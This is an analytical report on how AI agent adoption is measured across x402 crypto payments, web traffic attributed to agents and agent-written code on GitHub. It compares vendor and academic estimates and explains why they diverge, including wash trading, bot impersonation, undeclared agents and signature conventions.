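Lucas Shin, an analyst at Artemis, built the filter. *Coinbase-backed AI payments protocol wants to fix micropayment* (Reynolds, 2026) describes its two categories. In self-dealing, the same wallet is both buyer and seller. In wash trading, the seller funds the buyer's wallet, which sends the money back right after the purchase. For example, a seller could give a new wallet $50 and have it buy 5,000 one-cent queries. After ten rounds, the blockchain would show 50,000 payments worth $500, and the seller would still have the $50.

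CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth* reports that Artemis had flagged about 48% of x402 payments and 81% of their dollar value by December 2025. *x402 on Polygon* (Jun, 2026), written for the research firm Four Pillars, gives an average of 63.94% of payments from 9 November to 7 February, with a one-day peak of 90.21%. Another Four Pillars article from early 2026 reports that the share had dropped to the 20% range.

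These figures may all be right. If 90 of 100 payments are fake on one day and 300 of 1,000 on the next, the average of the daily shares is 60%, but about 35% of all payments are fake.

*Outsourced Cryptocurrency Wash Trading* (2024) notes that trading patterns alone can't prove that a transaction was a wash trade or identify who controlled the accounts, so it relies on American enforcement records.

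### Following the money back to its source

The usual signs of fake payments, such as identical amounts and regular timing, don't work well for x402, because an honest agent paying a fixed price per query shows them too. Ling and colleagues instead traced the source of each payer's funds, grouped wallets with a shared funder, and checked whether the money ever reached anyone outside the payer's group. They sorted 136.7 million payments on Base this way, worth $44.1 million, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026.

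| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or no money leaves a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% | 82 cents |
| Internal: payer and seller belong to one linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% | 9 cents |
| Unattributed: the researchers found no link | 15.0% | 29.1% | 63 cents |

The largest internal group belongs to a service called lnpay. A funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and the wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's collecting wallet. Of the $415,765 that arrived there, 98.3% went back to the funder.

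An internal payment may still be made for a customer. A company can hold wallets for its clients, bill them by card and settle on their behalf, and lnpay describes itself on its page as a payment gateway. Ling and colleagues make no claim about intent, but they do not count these payments as independent adoption.

The estimate of genuine spending is therefore a range, from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The minimum includes only payments from apparently unlinked payers to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue, while the maximum includes all payments that were not provably fictitious. The true figure could be well above the minimum because private services don't appear in the catalogue.

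### What a secret filter costs

Artemis keeps its detailed rules secret because operators could use them to avoid detection. As a result, outsiders can't tell why its figures change. CryptoRank reports that the December analysis covered over $335 million in payments. But Sandmark's *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments* (2026), which uses Artemis data through July, gives a total of $96.2 million.

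The filtered figures also conflict. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that Artemis's adjusted count peaked at 4.85 million payments a month, which implies at most 58 million in x402's first year. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a study Visa paid for and conducted with Artemis, reports 109.6 million adjusted payments by 21 April 2026.

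According to Sandmark, Artemis's filter flags 32.9% of 215.6 million payments, or about 71 million. About 41 million of those were on Solana, which leaves 30 million for all other networks. Ling and colleagues found 27.5 million self-payments on Base alone, so the filter can have removed very few of lnpay's 31.6 million payments, perhaps because the money returned through a separate funding wallet. Much of the volume that Artemis counts as real is therefore internal by the university team's definition.

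Other trackers publish their rules. One of x402station's tests (2026) flags any service that claims at least 1,000 calls from no more than two payers. An operator who reads the rule can get round that test by using three wallets. In July, x402station's rules flagged 13.4% of claimed calls, and it acknowledges that it can't see links between wallets. x402watch's *Wash Report* (2026) classed 48.9% of volume as real in May. Both are small services, and x402station sells its detailed results through x402.

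The same dispute arose in the market for NFTs, unique digital tokens often attached to artworks. CryptoSlam, a data site, changed its secret filter and removed from its figures about half the sales revenue linked to Blur, a marketplace. Unchained reports that Blur's management objected to the filter being opaque.

### Why anyone would fake a one-cent payment

High payment counts attract attention. The public index x402scan ranks services by completed payments, and promoters of several cryptocurrencies cite payment volume. Faking payments costs almost nothing because facilitators pay the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $355,583 in fees, or a quarter of a cent each, none of it paid by the people making the payments. The lnpay group spent $6,917 that it did not get back.

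On 1 January 2026 Coinbase began charging for each payment it handled, and the daily count began its largest sustained fall that day. This fits the idea that free processing had encouraged the traffic. But some of the large operators were winding down in the same weeks, and the study can't separate the two causes.

Earlier crypto markets had similar wash trading. Victor and Weintraud (2021), in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, found that it consisted mostly of self-trades and trades between pairs of accounts. *A Game of NFTs* (2022) traced 97% of the NFT wash-trading volume it found to one marketplace, LooksRare, which paid users in its own tokens according to how much they traded.

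Some of the early surge came from speculators, who used x402 in October 2025 to buy newly created units of a meme coin called PING. They spent real money, but their purchases are not evidence of agents buying services. Developers also test their products with real payments. Erik Reppel, who founded x402 at Coinbase, told Reynolds that people will use an open standard in unintended ways.

### Scripts and agents

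In *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million payments totaling $52.7 million on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. The average is 26 cents, but few payments are near that size. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported findings from the analytics firm Chainalysis that more than 87% of payments on Base are below 10 cents. A smaller number of larger payments, many of them fictitious, pull the average up.

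TRM removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. It then used two tests to estimate how much of that came from agents. The permissive test counted payers whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount, and 7.5% of the money passed, or about $1.9 million. The strict test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer to have bought from several sellers or joined a public register of agents. Only 0.6% passed, or about $150,000.

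Neither test can identify an agent with certainty, because a scheduled script leaves the same record. An agent that made a thousand one-cent queries to Firecrawl and bought nothing else would fail both tests, while a script that called three services at different prices every day could pass both. Hodge acknowledges that the method may miss agents with a single purpose. TRM sells compliance tools, and the article ends with the claim that agent payments will need their own compliance.

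In January 2026, 30 new wallets on Polygon made 1.93 million payments, almost all for exactly one cent and to the same address. Each wallet made about 3,800 payments a day, at a steady rate around the clock, until activity dropped sharply at the start of February. The address belongs to AIsa, a platform that charges agents for data from sites such as X. Four Pillars concluded that the wallets could be agents collecting data on a schedule or bots inflating the payment count, and the payment records are not enough to tell which.

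The lnpay page that Ling and colleagues cite uses the name "AIsa Payment Gateway", so the same business may be behind both the Polygon payments and the circular transfers on Base. If so, the 30 wallets were probably internal too, though they could still have been collecting data for customers.

### Estimates side by side

The next table compares longer-run estimates, including *Opening Bell* (2026) from Copper, a digital-asset firm. Copper's head of research found that one month of self-payments made up 44% of the reported total.

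| Source | Period and networks | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026, all x402 | – | $15.0 million |
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026, Base | $44.1 million | $0.19–20.3 million |
| Copper | October 2025 to July 2026, Base and Solana | $52 million | $29 million (Base only) |
| Sandmark, from Artemis data | October 2025 to July 2026, seven networks | $96.2 million | $59.8 million |
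| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026, three networks | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |

Even the unfiltered totals depend on a judgement, because the blockchain doesn't record which transfers are x402 payments. Ling and colleagues counted only signed transfers submitted by a listed facilitator. Counting all signed transfers of that type would have raised their total from $44.1 million to $772 million.

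### The fall since late 2025

Payments rose steeply in late 2025 and then collapsed in every series that covers those months. Unfiltered payments fell from an average of 731,000 a day in December to 57,000 in February, according to Hoang's *AI Agents Were Supposed to Power a New Economy on Blockchain* (2026). Artemis's adjusted volume fell from $5.15 million in November to $1.19 million in May. On Base, distinct paying wallets fell from 175,234 in October to 14,581 in January.

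Growth figures depend on the starting point. Reppel described 78,000 payments in one day in March as growth of about 108% a month from a year earlier, when there were 158 in a whole week. But the March figure was 89% lower than December's. Chainalysis reported in October that cumulative payments on Base had risen from about 1,500 to more than 138 million in 15 months. A cumulative total can't fall, even when payments slow down. In Ling and colleagues' data, more than four-fifths of the payments up to June had been made by New Year.

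Chainalysis also found that about 90% of active wallets now receive another deposit within 30 days, up from 71%. Grigera Naón reports this as a sign that developers are funding continuing work, but an operator topping up many scripted wallets would produce the same result. Fictitious payers on Base typically stayed active for 220 days, compared with 16 days for customers of advertised services, so continued activity is poor evidence of a real buyer.

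Polygon accounts for most of the apparent recovery in Artemis's July figures. Adjusted volume reached $32.0 million, six times the November peak, with only 2.4% of volume flagged, but $29.0 million of the unfiltered total was on Polygon. Polygon was refunding fees to facilitators and handled between 224,000 and 248,000 payments almost every day. Sandmark thinks this looks more like one large automated process than thousands of users. TRM's total covers Polygon into September but is too small to include much of this flow. On Base, volume had stayed between $1.4 million and $2.2 million a month since March.

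Later estimates are closer to the Base figures. On 12 October, x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) cited another source's total of $1.24 million for 30 days. x402intel, a small data seller, could tie only $32,900 of payments on Base to known sellers, though it saw only 30% of calls. Its latest update, *New on-chain record* (2026), reports that distinct buyers passed 16,000 on 20 November, up from 13,000. That may be real growth, but each buyer is a wallet, and one user can have several. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* found in late October that 446 addresses made 87% of the agent payments it recorded, and could name an agent behind only 584 of 39,843 payers.

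All these estimates miss payments made elsewhere. Stripe and the payments network Tempo run a rival protocol in which an agent can make thousands of purchases in a session that puts only two transactions on the blockchain. An agent that books a flight with its owner's card leaves no public record.

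## Web traffic attributed to agents

When an agent books a flight with its owner's card, the airline's web server logs every page the agent requests. Firms that protect websites from bots, including DataDome, HUMAN Security, Cequence and Arkose Labs, add up such logs across their customers and publish the totals, which the press reports as evidence of how fast agents are spreading. Large numbers help these firms sell their services, and each firm can count only the traffic on its own customers' sites.

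### How a website recognises an agent

A request to a website normally includes a User-Agent header, a line of text that names the program making the request. OpenAI's page fetcher sends "ChatGPT-User" and Anthropic's sends "Claude-User". A programmer can put anything in this line, so the name doesn't prove which program made the request.

DataDome (2026) sent requests under a ChatGPT-style name to about 700,000 sites, and 79.7% let them through. Many sites let all visitors in, so this doesn't show that the sites were fooled. In another DataDome test, 65.3% of 21,491 popular sites let in all ten test bots (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*).

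A program's network address is harder to fake than its name. Some AI companies publish the addresses their programs use, so a website can check whether a request labeled "ChatGPT-User" really came from OpenAI. But DataDome found that 80% of AI agents identified themselves by name alone.

Websites can also examine technical traits and behaviour, such as encryption settings, screen size, mouse movements and the timing of requests. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six agents, several older bots and human visitors to test sites they had built. ChatGPT Agent, which runs in OpenAI's cloud, was the only visitor with a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels. A classifier trained on these visits identified the visitor correctly 59.6% of the time from network addresses, 93.1% from browser traits and 99.3% from everything combined. In *Whose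 Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reached 100% in a similar test.

Results on live sites would probably be worse. The human visits in the study by Fayolle and colleagues came from just two computers, both running Linux. Agents are also rare among real visitors, so even a good test overcounts them. If one visit in 1,000 comes from an agent, and a test classifies 99% of agent visits and 99% of human visits correctly, then out of a million visits it flags 990 of the 1,000 agent visits and 9,990 of the 999,000 human visits. About 91% of the visits it attributes to agents are therefore human.

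A cryptographic signature is the strongest evidence of an agent's identity. Under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, the company behind an agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs its requests with the secret key, and the website checks the signatures with the public one. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. ChatGPT Agent sends signature headers, but *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for letting websites set conditions for agents, lists the scheme as a draft standard as of September.

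### Bots that pose as agents

In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, attributes the visits to attackers trying stolen passwords in bulk. Cequence, which reported the attack, put the volume at about one and a half times all the genuine agent visits it counted across five industries that week, which implies about 276,000 genuine visits. Counting both as agent traffic would give a total of about 690,000 visits, 60% of them from the attack.

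*81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake* (Forrester, 2026) examines the logs of a brand-new website and reports that most of the visits labeled as coming from AI assistants were fake. DataDome's rates are far lower. TechIntelPro reports that nearly 2.4% of PerplexityBot requests were fake, the highest impersonation rate of any crawler on DataDome's network in early 2026. DataDome also caught 16.4 million requests falsely identified as a Meta crawler and 7.9 million falsely identified as ChatGPT-User, which together equal about 0.3% of the 7.9 billion AI requests it recorded in January and February.

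Both findings could be right. Bots that scan for security weaknesses visit obscure sites too, while assistants mostly fetch pages that somebody has asked about. If scanners sent 100 fake assistant requests to every site, fakes would make up 0.1% of assistant traffic at a site with 100,000 real requests and 82% at a site with 22. Forrester's percentage therefore can't be applied to the whole web. DataDome's rates are probably too low because they exclude fakes it failed to catch.

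### Agents that look like people

Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reports that Arkose Labs found no verified identity in 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September 2026. The data came from Arkose's customers in banking, gaming, technology and travel. A site that counted only agents with a verified identity would have recorded about one in 43 of these sessions. Lagonsin does not give the number of sessions, and Arkose sells a tool for classifying agents, which it announced in June. The percentage also covers only agents that Arkose recognised by other means, so any it missed would be additional.

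One of the undeclared agents is Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September. It runs a browser in the cloud and can fill in forms, book travel and buy things. It looks like an ordinary copy of Chrome to the websites it visits.

Cequence detected a similar agent on the website of a large telecom carrier. In September, one day after a big consumer platform released a personal agent, the site began to receive an unfamiliar kind of automated request. Within three weeks, these requests rose from about 100 a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts while appearing to be a normal desktop browser. The timing fits Muse, although Pogorelec doesn't name the agent.

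A browser update exposed this traffic as automated. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, while the share of this traffic using it rose from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours. One company updating a fleet of cloud browsers would produce a jump like that. Until then, a count based on names would have recorded these visits as human.

Agents that run on a user's own computer are even harder to detect. Fayolle and colleagues found that OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome use the user's network address and often have the same encryption fingerprint as the user's browser. Some agents also pass the tests that websites use to screen out bots, so sites that rely on those tests to identify people will count these agents as human.

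Undeclared traffic can also come from large AI companies. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked AI services questions about pages on two sites they controlled, using web addresses tagged to show which service they had asked. Requests from xAI were labelled as Safari and Chrome on a Mac and came from more than a thousand networks. In a sample of 100, only 38 came from hosting providers, so neither the browser name nor the network address would usually have identified them as AI traffic.

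Stricter filters can make the undercount worse. Arkose rated 96.8% of sessions from an agent called Instinct as medium or high risk because the agent used techniques that attackers also use, but Arkose linked none of the sessions to an attack. A filter that discarded medium- and high-risk sessions would have removed nearly all of Instinct's real use.

### What the headline figures count

DataDome reported that AI agent traffic on its network grew 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026, to nearly 25 billion requests. Most of these did not come from agents that work through a task. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that two Meta crawlers made 12.4 billion of the requests, or 49.7%. One gathers text for training Meta's models and the other indexes pages for its AI search.

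Agentic browsers, which an agent controls to click and type on web pages, made 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August. September's requests were about 0.7% of the quarter's average monthly total, so the increase barely changed the headline figure. The proportions were similar in HUMAN's data for 2025. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports that agents made up about 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in that data, and crawlers and scrapers made up the rest.

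HUMAN's monthly index, which covers agents only, is closer to what a forecaster needs. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the index in October was 2.6 times its September level and that Muse made 59% of the requests. Muse's share had been about 40% in September, so traffic from all other agents rose by about 78%, and Muse accounted for roughly 70% of the total increase. Muse's traffic grew partly because it had existed for only about three weeks of September.

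Estimates of Muse's share also depend on the period. HUMAN first estimated 72%, a daily average over a period it didn't state. DataDome estimated 33% of agentic browser requests in September, but it detected Muse only in the last nine days of the month.

A request count can be close to a user count by coincidence. Meta said in October that more than 10 million people had set up Muse and that about a quarter used it on any given day, or at least 2.5 million people. DataDome recorded 29.1 million Muse requests in 12 days, or 2.4 million a day. One errand can take dozens of requests, which raises the count, but most of the sites Muse visits are probably not DataDome customers, which lowers it. The two numbers match only because these errors roughly cancel.

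### Why requests can change when use does not

The number of requests per task varies between products. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher sent a median of six requests per question, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's sent one. If 1,000 people moved from Claude to xAI's Grok and asked the same questions, websites would log roughly six times as many requests from them. Errors also add requests. OpenAI's fetcher made three to eight requests when a test page returned a server error, and xAI's made 57 to 77 when it encountered an endless chain of redirects.

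Stored copies of pages cause undercounting. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each answered one customer's question from a page they had fetched for another. OpenAI kept a copy for about 30 minutes, and Anthropic kept one for a day or more. If somebody asked about the same page every minute for a day, OpenAI would fetch it about 48 times for 1,440 questions, and Anthropic might fetch it once. The undercount is therefore largest for popular pages.

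A change in how long companies keep copies of web pages could also look like a change in demand. In DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026), requests from ChatGPT-User fell 6% from the previous quarter, while visits by people clicking through from ChatGPT rose 17%. More reuse of stored pages would explain the fall, but so would ChatGPT answering more questions without looking anything up.

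DataDome also tracks requests to MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside services. About 79% of these requests were of four types that only open a connection or list what a server offers. An agent that connects to ten servers and uses only one still adds to the count ten times.

The figures also depend on each vendor's mix of customers, and a single large shop joining or leaving could shift the total. DataDome's second-quarter report drew on more than 400 enterprises. HUMAN has about 1,200 customers, and retail, media and travel account for over 95% of their AI-driven traffic. At one DataDome customer, agentic traffic was 9.75% of all traffic over 30 days, while AI traffic averaged 1.25% across all DataDome customers' sites over a year.

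Estimates of the share of web traffic that comes from bots of every kind can vary widely with the mix of traffic measured and the method used. eWeek's *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online as Chrome Becomes Their Top Disguise* gives a figure from the security company Thales, and The Manila Times' *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says* (2026) gives one from Fastly, which delivers web pages for other companies. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, measured its own sites.

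| Who measured | Period | Bots' share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, web pages only | One week to 5 June 2026 | 57.4% | Rijo |
| Thales | 2025 | 53% | eWeek |
| Wikimedia, page views | Not stated (presented July 2025) | 35% | Wikimedia |
| Fastly | Third quarter of 2025 | 29% | The Manila Times |
| DataDome | July 2025 to June 2026 | 26.5% | Rijo |

DataDome's figure is low partly because about 60% of its customers use another service that filters out some bots before the traffic reaches DataDome. Cloudflare measures traffic before that kind of filtering.

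New detection rules can change past traffic figures. Around May 2025, Wikimedia noticed unusually high traffic that seemed to be human, mostly from Brazil. It updated its detection rules and applied them to the data from March to August, and NDTV reports that much of the May and June surge turned out to be bots built to avoid detection. Recalculating the earlier months kept Wikimedia's figures comparable over time. If a company applies a new rule only to later data, its chart will show a sudden rise in bot traffic even if the actual amount has not changed.

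Wikimedia's correction is more credible than a vendor's index because Wikimedia sells no bot protection, but it counts all bots, not just agents, and covers only Wikimedia's own sites. The university studies measure how particular agents behave on test sites, and none of them estimates how many agents are visiting the web.

### What signatures would change

If the marketplace that Cequence described had counted only signed visits, its total would have included none of the 414,210 password guesses. Signatures would help less with undercounting, because agents running on people's own computers would probably stay unsigned. A company can keep a signing key secret on its own servers, but anyone, including impostors, could copy a key shipped inside an open-source program such as OpenClaw. A missing signature would therefore not show that a visitor was human.

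Wider use of signing would look like growth in agent use. If the share of agent sessions with a verified identity rose from Arkose's 2.3% to 10% while total agent sessions stayed constant, the count of verified sessions would more than quadruple. An analyst would need to know what share of agent sessions were signed in each period to interpret the trend.

A signature also identifies the company that runs the agent, not the person using it. All of Muse's users could share one key, so a website would learn that Meta's agent had visited 10,000 times but not whether that was 10,000 people or 50. Tests like those of Chen and colleagues could estimate how many requests an agent typically sends per task, and dividing signed requests by that number would give a rough count of tasks. The count would still miss repeat questions about the same page that the agent answers from a stored copy.

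## Agent-written code in public repositories

Coding agents are easier to trace than agents on the web, because many of them sign their work and open-source code is public. Each commit, or saved change, has a message and a named author, and by default Claude Code adds a line to the message naming Claude as co-author. Codex does not sign its commits, but it usually works on a branch, a parallel version of the code, with a name beginning "codex/". It then opens a pull request, which is a request for a project's maintainers to merge the changes into the main version. GitHub's Copilot agent opens pull requests from its own account. Developers also leave traces in files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which describe for agents how a project works.

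An agent configuration file shows that somebody prepared a project for an agent, and a commit signed by an agent usually shows that the agent wrote some of the code. A pull request shows only that a person or program proposed a change.

### Choosing 128,018 projects

*Agentic Much?* searched for all of these traces at once. On 29 August 2025, its researchers took a list of public GitHub projects with at least ten stars. They excluded forks (copies of other projects) and kept those with at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some activity in the previous three months. That left 130,621 projects. The researchers later dropped about 2,600 of these, mostly because they could no longer find them on GitHub.

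The sample covers under 0.1% of GitHub's hundreds of millions of projects and was chosen to resemble working software. It contains no projects created after August 2025, which probably lowers the estimate because young projects use agents most. Agent files appeared in 26% of the youngest tenth of the sample and 8% of the oldest tenth.

The researchers wrote 196 search rules for 63 agents. They checked each project's files as of 21 February 2026, and its commits and pull requests since the start of 2025. They counted a project as an adopter if it had at least one match.

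### From 22.20% to 28.66%

The file test identified 15,467 projects as adopters, including 2,606 that kept their agent files off the public site. The commit test identified another 12,951 among the remaining 112,551 projects. The total is 28,418 adopters, or 22.20% of the 128,018 projects.

The higher estimate adds projects that both tests missed. Of the 15,467 projects with file evidence, 9,440 (61.03%) also had agent commits. If the commit test catches the same share of agent users among projects without files, the 12,951 it found there stand for a larger number:

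12,951 / 0.6103 ≈ 21,220

(15,467 + 21,220) / 128,018 = 28.66%

Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. It works only if being caught once doesn't change a fish's chance of being caught again. That assumption probably fails here, because developers who hide one trace tend to hide others. Agent commits appeared in 65% of the projects with visible agent files but in only 44% of the 2,606 projects that kept theirs private. Using 44% in the calculation raises the estimate to about 35%.

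The estimate could also be too high, because files can stay in a project long after its developers stop using an agent. If all 6,027 projects with file evidence but no agent commits had stopped using agents, adoption would be 17.5%. That figure is probably too low, because half of the 500 projects examined whose share of agent commits had fallen to zero had added or edited agent files since.

They also checked about 400 matches of each kind by hand and found no clear errors among the files, eight among the commits and one among the pull requests. But they drew all three samples from projects with both file and commit evidence, where a match is most likely to be right. The check did not cover projects identified by commits or pull requests alone, which make up 46% of the lower estimate.

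### Versions of the study

*Agentic Much?* has given three pairs of adoption estimates. The first version covered 129,134 projects to the end of October 2025 and estimated adoption at 15.85% to 22.60%. The accepted journal version has the February figures, and a footnote gives 31.63% to 38.23% for the end of May 2026. The lower estimate rose by two-fifths in under four months, from 15.85% to 22.20%, but comparing the first version's upper estimate (22.60%) with February's lower one (22.20%) would wrongly suggest that adoption had stalled.

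The May figures may include some false matches. On 16 April, Microsoft's VS Code editor began adding "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits by default. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that it did so even when Copilot had not helped and the user had turned AI features off. Microsoft soon reversed the change, but a project counts as an adopter after just one such commit.

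### How much work the adopters give to agents

A project with one agent commit counts the same as a project that agents mostly write. Among adopters with visible agent commits, the median share of commits made with an agent was 6.7%. Agents assisted more than a fifth of commits in about 3,550 projects, or 2.8% of the whole sample. *What 220,000 Pull Requests Reveal About Where Coding Agents Actually Excel* (Raida and Hou, 2026) reports that among 2,361 popular repositories with agent pull requests, the median repository had only one or two per quarter.

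Agents' share of commits understates their share of code, since the median agent commit added 31 lines and the median human commit 11. It also misses unsigned work, because Claude Code has a setting that removes the co-author line and some developers commit agent-written code themselves. Projects about AI agents and language models had very high file-level adoption but only average shares of agent commits. The researchers suspect these developers know the tools well enough to switch off the signatures.

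### When the marks change and the use does not

Cursor signed almost no commits before February 2026, then began signing about a million a month, according to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026). A chart of signed commits would show a sudden jump, even though developers had been using Cursor for years.

Counts of agent-related files are also an unreliable measure of adoption. *AgentTorrent* (2026), a dataset of agent instructions and settings, holds 62,374 items from 10,944 projects. It has four times as many items as its March predecessor but only 2.3 times as many projects, and part of the growth in projects came from adding another agent, OpenCode, to the search. Some files are weak evidence that an agent was used. *GHAgentCI* (2026), which covers the automated jobs that GitHub runs for a project, notes that Copilot's setup file prepares an agent without starting one.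 A key for Anthropic's models can likewise appear in a job that never calls an agent.

Counts of agent-written pull requests can change by more than a third depending on what evidence is accepted. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) began with 4.56 million possible agent pull requests and dropped 38%, nearly all because the branch name was the only evidence of an agent. Excluding these removes some false matches, since anyone can name a branch "codex/fix", but it must also remove real work by Codex, which leaves few other marks. *Agentic Much?* accepts branch names as evidence.

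Platform logs avoid this problem. *AgentLogs* (2026) collected records of 635,886 sessions, including failed ones, that GitHub's cloud agents ran in 40,565 popular public repositories. Comparisons based on logs still depend on the unit counted. The code editor Zed publishes figures from users who agreed to share data, and over 90 days its own agent had 939,000 sessions to Claude's 703,000. Claude's sessions were about twice as long, so a count of exchanges would put Claude ahead.

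### Pull-request volumes in 2026

GitHub's own figures are much larger than any outsider's. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 110 million pull requests in September began with an agent's draft, over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. The podcast AI & I, which interviewed GitHub's chief operating officer, gives the March count as 17 million. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) dates the 17 million to June, which would mean the sixfold rise took three months instead of six.

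These figures imply that the rest of GitHub's pull requests also grew, from about 83 million in March to as many as 165 million in September. People are unlikely to have doubled their output in half a year, so some of these pull requests are probably agent work that GitHub did not recognise.

Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) counts about 2.1 million pull requests a week marked as agent-written on public GitHub in late October, or 9 million a month. If GitHub's own figure for agent pull requests is right and includes private projects, these marked public ones are about a twelfth of the total. Copilot has 4.7 million paying users, but its agent opened only about 12,000 public pull requests in a week.

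Amplifying's own totals also conflict. It credits Claude Code with 1.6 million pull requests a week but only 4.2 million in all, less than three weeks' worth at that rate. Amplifying calls the all-time figure the least reliable in its table because it comes from matching template text.

Two other counts use narrower samples. aiworld.eu's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) searched a million repositories for agents named as co-authors, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects.

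| What the share covers | Date | Agent share of pull requests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of GitHub | March 2026 | 17% | EconoTimes |
| One million repositories | May 2026 | 10% | aiworld.eu |
| AI research projects | June 2026 | 17% | *Comprehension Audits* |
| All of GitHub | September 2026 | over 40% | EconoTimes |
| 1,805 recent public pull requests | October 2026 | 21% | Amplifying |
| Public pull requests in 32 languages | October 2026 | 30.1% | Amplifying |

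Both October figures come from the same tracker. Sampling error for a sample of 1,805 is only about two percentage points, so the gap probably comes from when Amplifying took the sample and which projects each figure includes.

### Merge rates

Opening a pull request takes one prompt, so the share that maintainers merge should be more informative than the number opened. Amplifying gives recent merge rates of 91.6% for Claude Code, 86.4% for Codex and 68.4% for Copilot.

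These merge rates depend on whether open pull requests are counted. If maintainers merge 60 of 100 pull requests, close 15 and leave 25 open, the merge rate is 60% of the total but 80% of those decided. LogicStar, another tracker, uses the second method. It also warns against comparing agents, because Copilot opens drafts before anyone has approved the work, while Codex opens a pull request only after its user has agreed. Codex's failures therefore tend not to be counted.

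Many of the merges are also by developers accepting their own agents' work in projects they run alone. Merge rates inside companies can be very different. Hyrax (2026) quotes figures from the analytics firm LinearB, whose customers accepted 32.7% of bot-authored code and 84.4% of human-authored code. Both sets of figures can be right, because the "bot-authored" category excludes agent-written code that developers submitted themselves.

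### Separating human review from automated review

It is harder to tell whether a second person looked at a change, because AI tools now review code too. Amplifying's *Methodology* describes two measures. A weekly series counts merged pull requests with no recorded review, so it leaves out those reviewed only by a bot. For a smaller sample, Amplifying counts a pull request as human-reviewed only if it has a reviewer who is neither its author nor a bot.

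The stricter test still depends on recognising bots. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identify AI reviewers by standard text in their comments or by accounts that their makers control, and they found an AI review on 8.8% of 2.83 million agent pull requests. An agent that posts through its owner's account, without the standard text, would be counted as a person. Some of these agents might be identifiable by their speed. When one company's tool reviewed another's work, the median first review arrived after 1.2 minutes.

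Amplifying's sample covers projects that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars. Its *Autonomy* (2026) reports that 55.7% of 230 merged agent pull requests from May and June had a human reviewer. By August the share was 44% of 268. Each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall. A change in the mix of agents could, since Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) puts human review at 79.5% for Copilot and 32% for Codex.

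In other studies, the share of agent pull requests that receive no human review ranges from about an eighth to three-fifths. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a figure of 61.4%. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the unreviewed share fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate for people. That study identified agents by their accounts, so it would count Copilot's work but miss much of what Claude Code does under its user's name. In the AI research projects, people reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with AI traces. The review rate was below 30% for accounts that submitted unusually large numbers of changes.

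Treude and Baltes point out that developers increasingly check code inside a conversation with the agent, which leaves no comment on the pull request. The share of pull requests that appear unreviewed could therefore rise even if people were checking every change.

### What it costs to fake a merged change

Merging a change into an established project, unlike starring it on GitHub, requires approval from a maintainer, who usually has no reason to help a stranger inflate adoption figures.

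AI agents have made writing a code change nearly effortless. Neil, a maintainer, describes in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (2026) how somebody can ask Claude to list interesting projects, find faults in them and open pull requests to fix them, all to build a GitHub profile that impresses recruiters. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examines pull requests that maintainers flagged as low-quality AI work. These peaked in May 2026, and maintainers rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days. The low merge rate is partly a result of how the sample was selected, since maintainers seldom flag a change they like.

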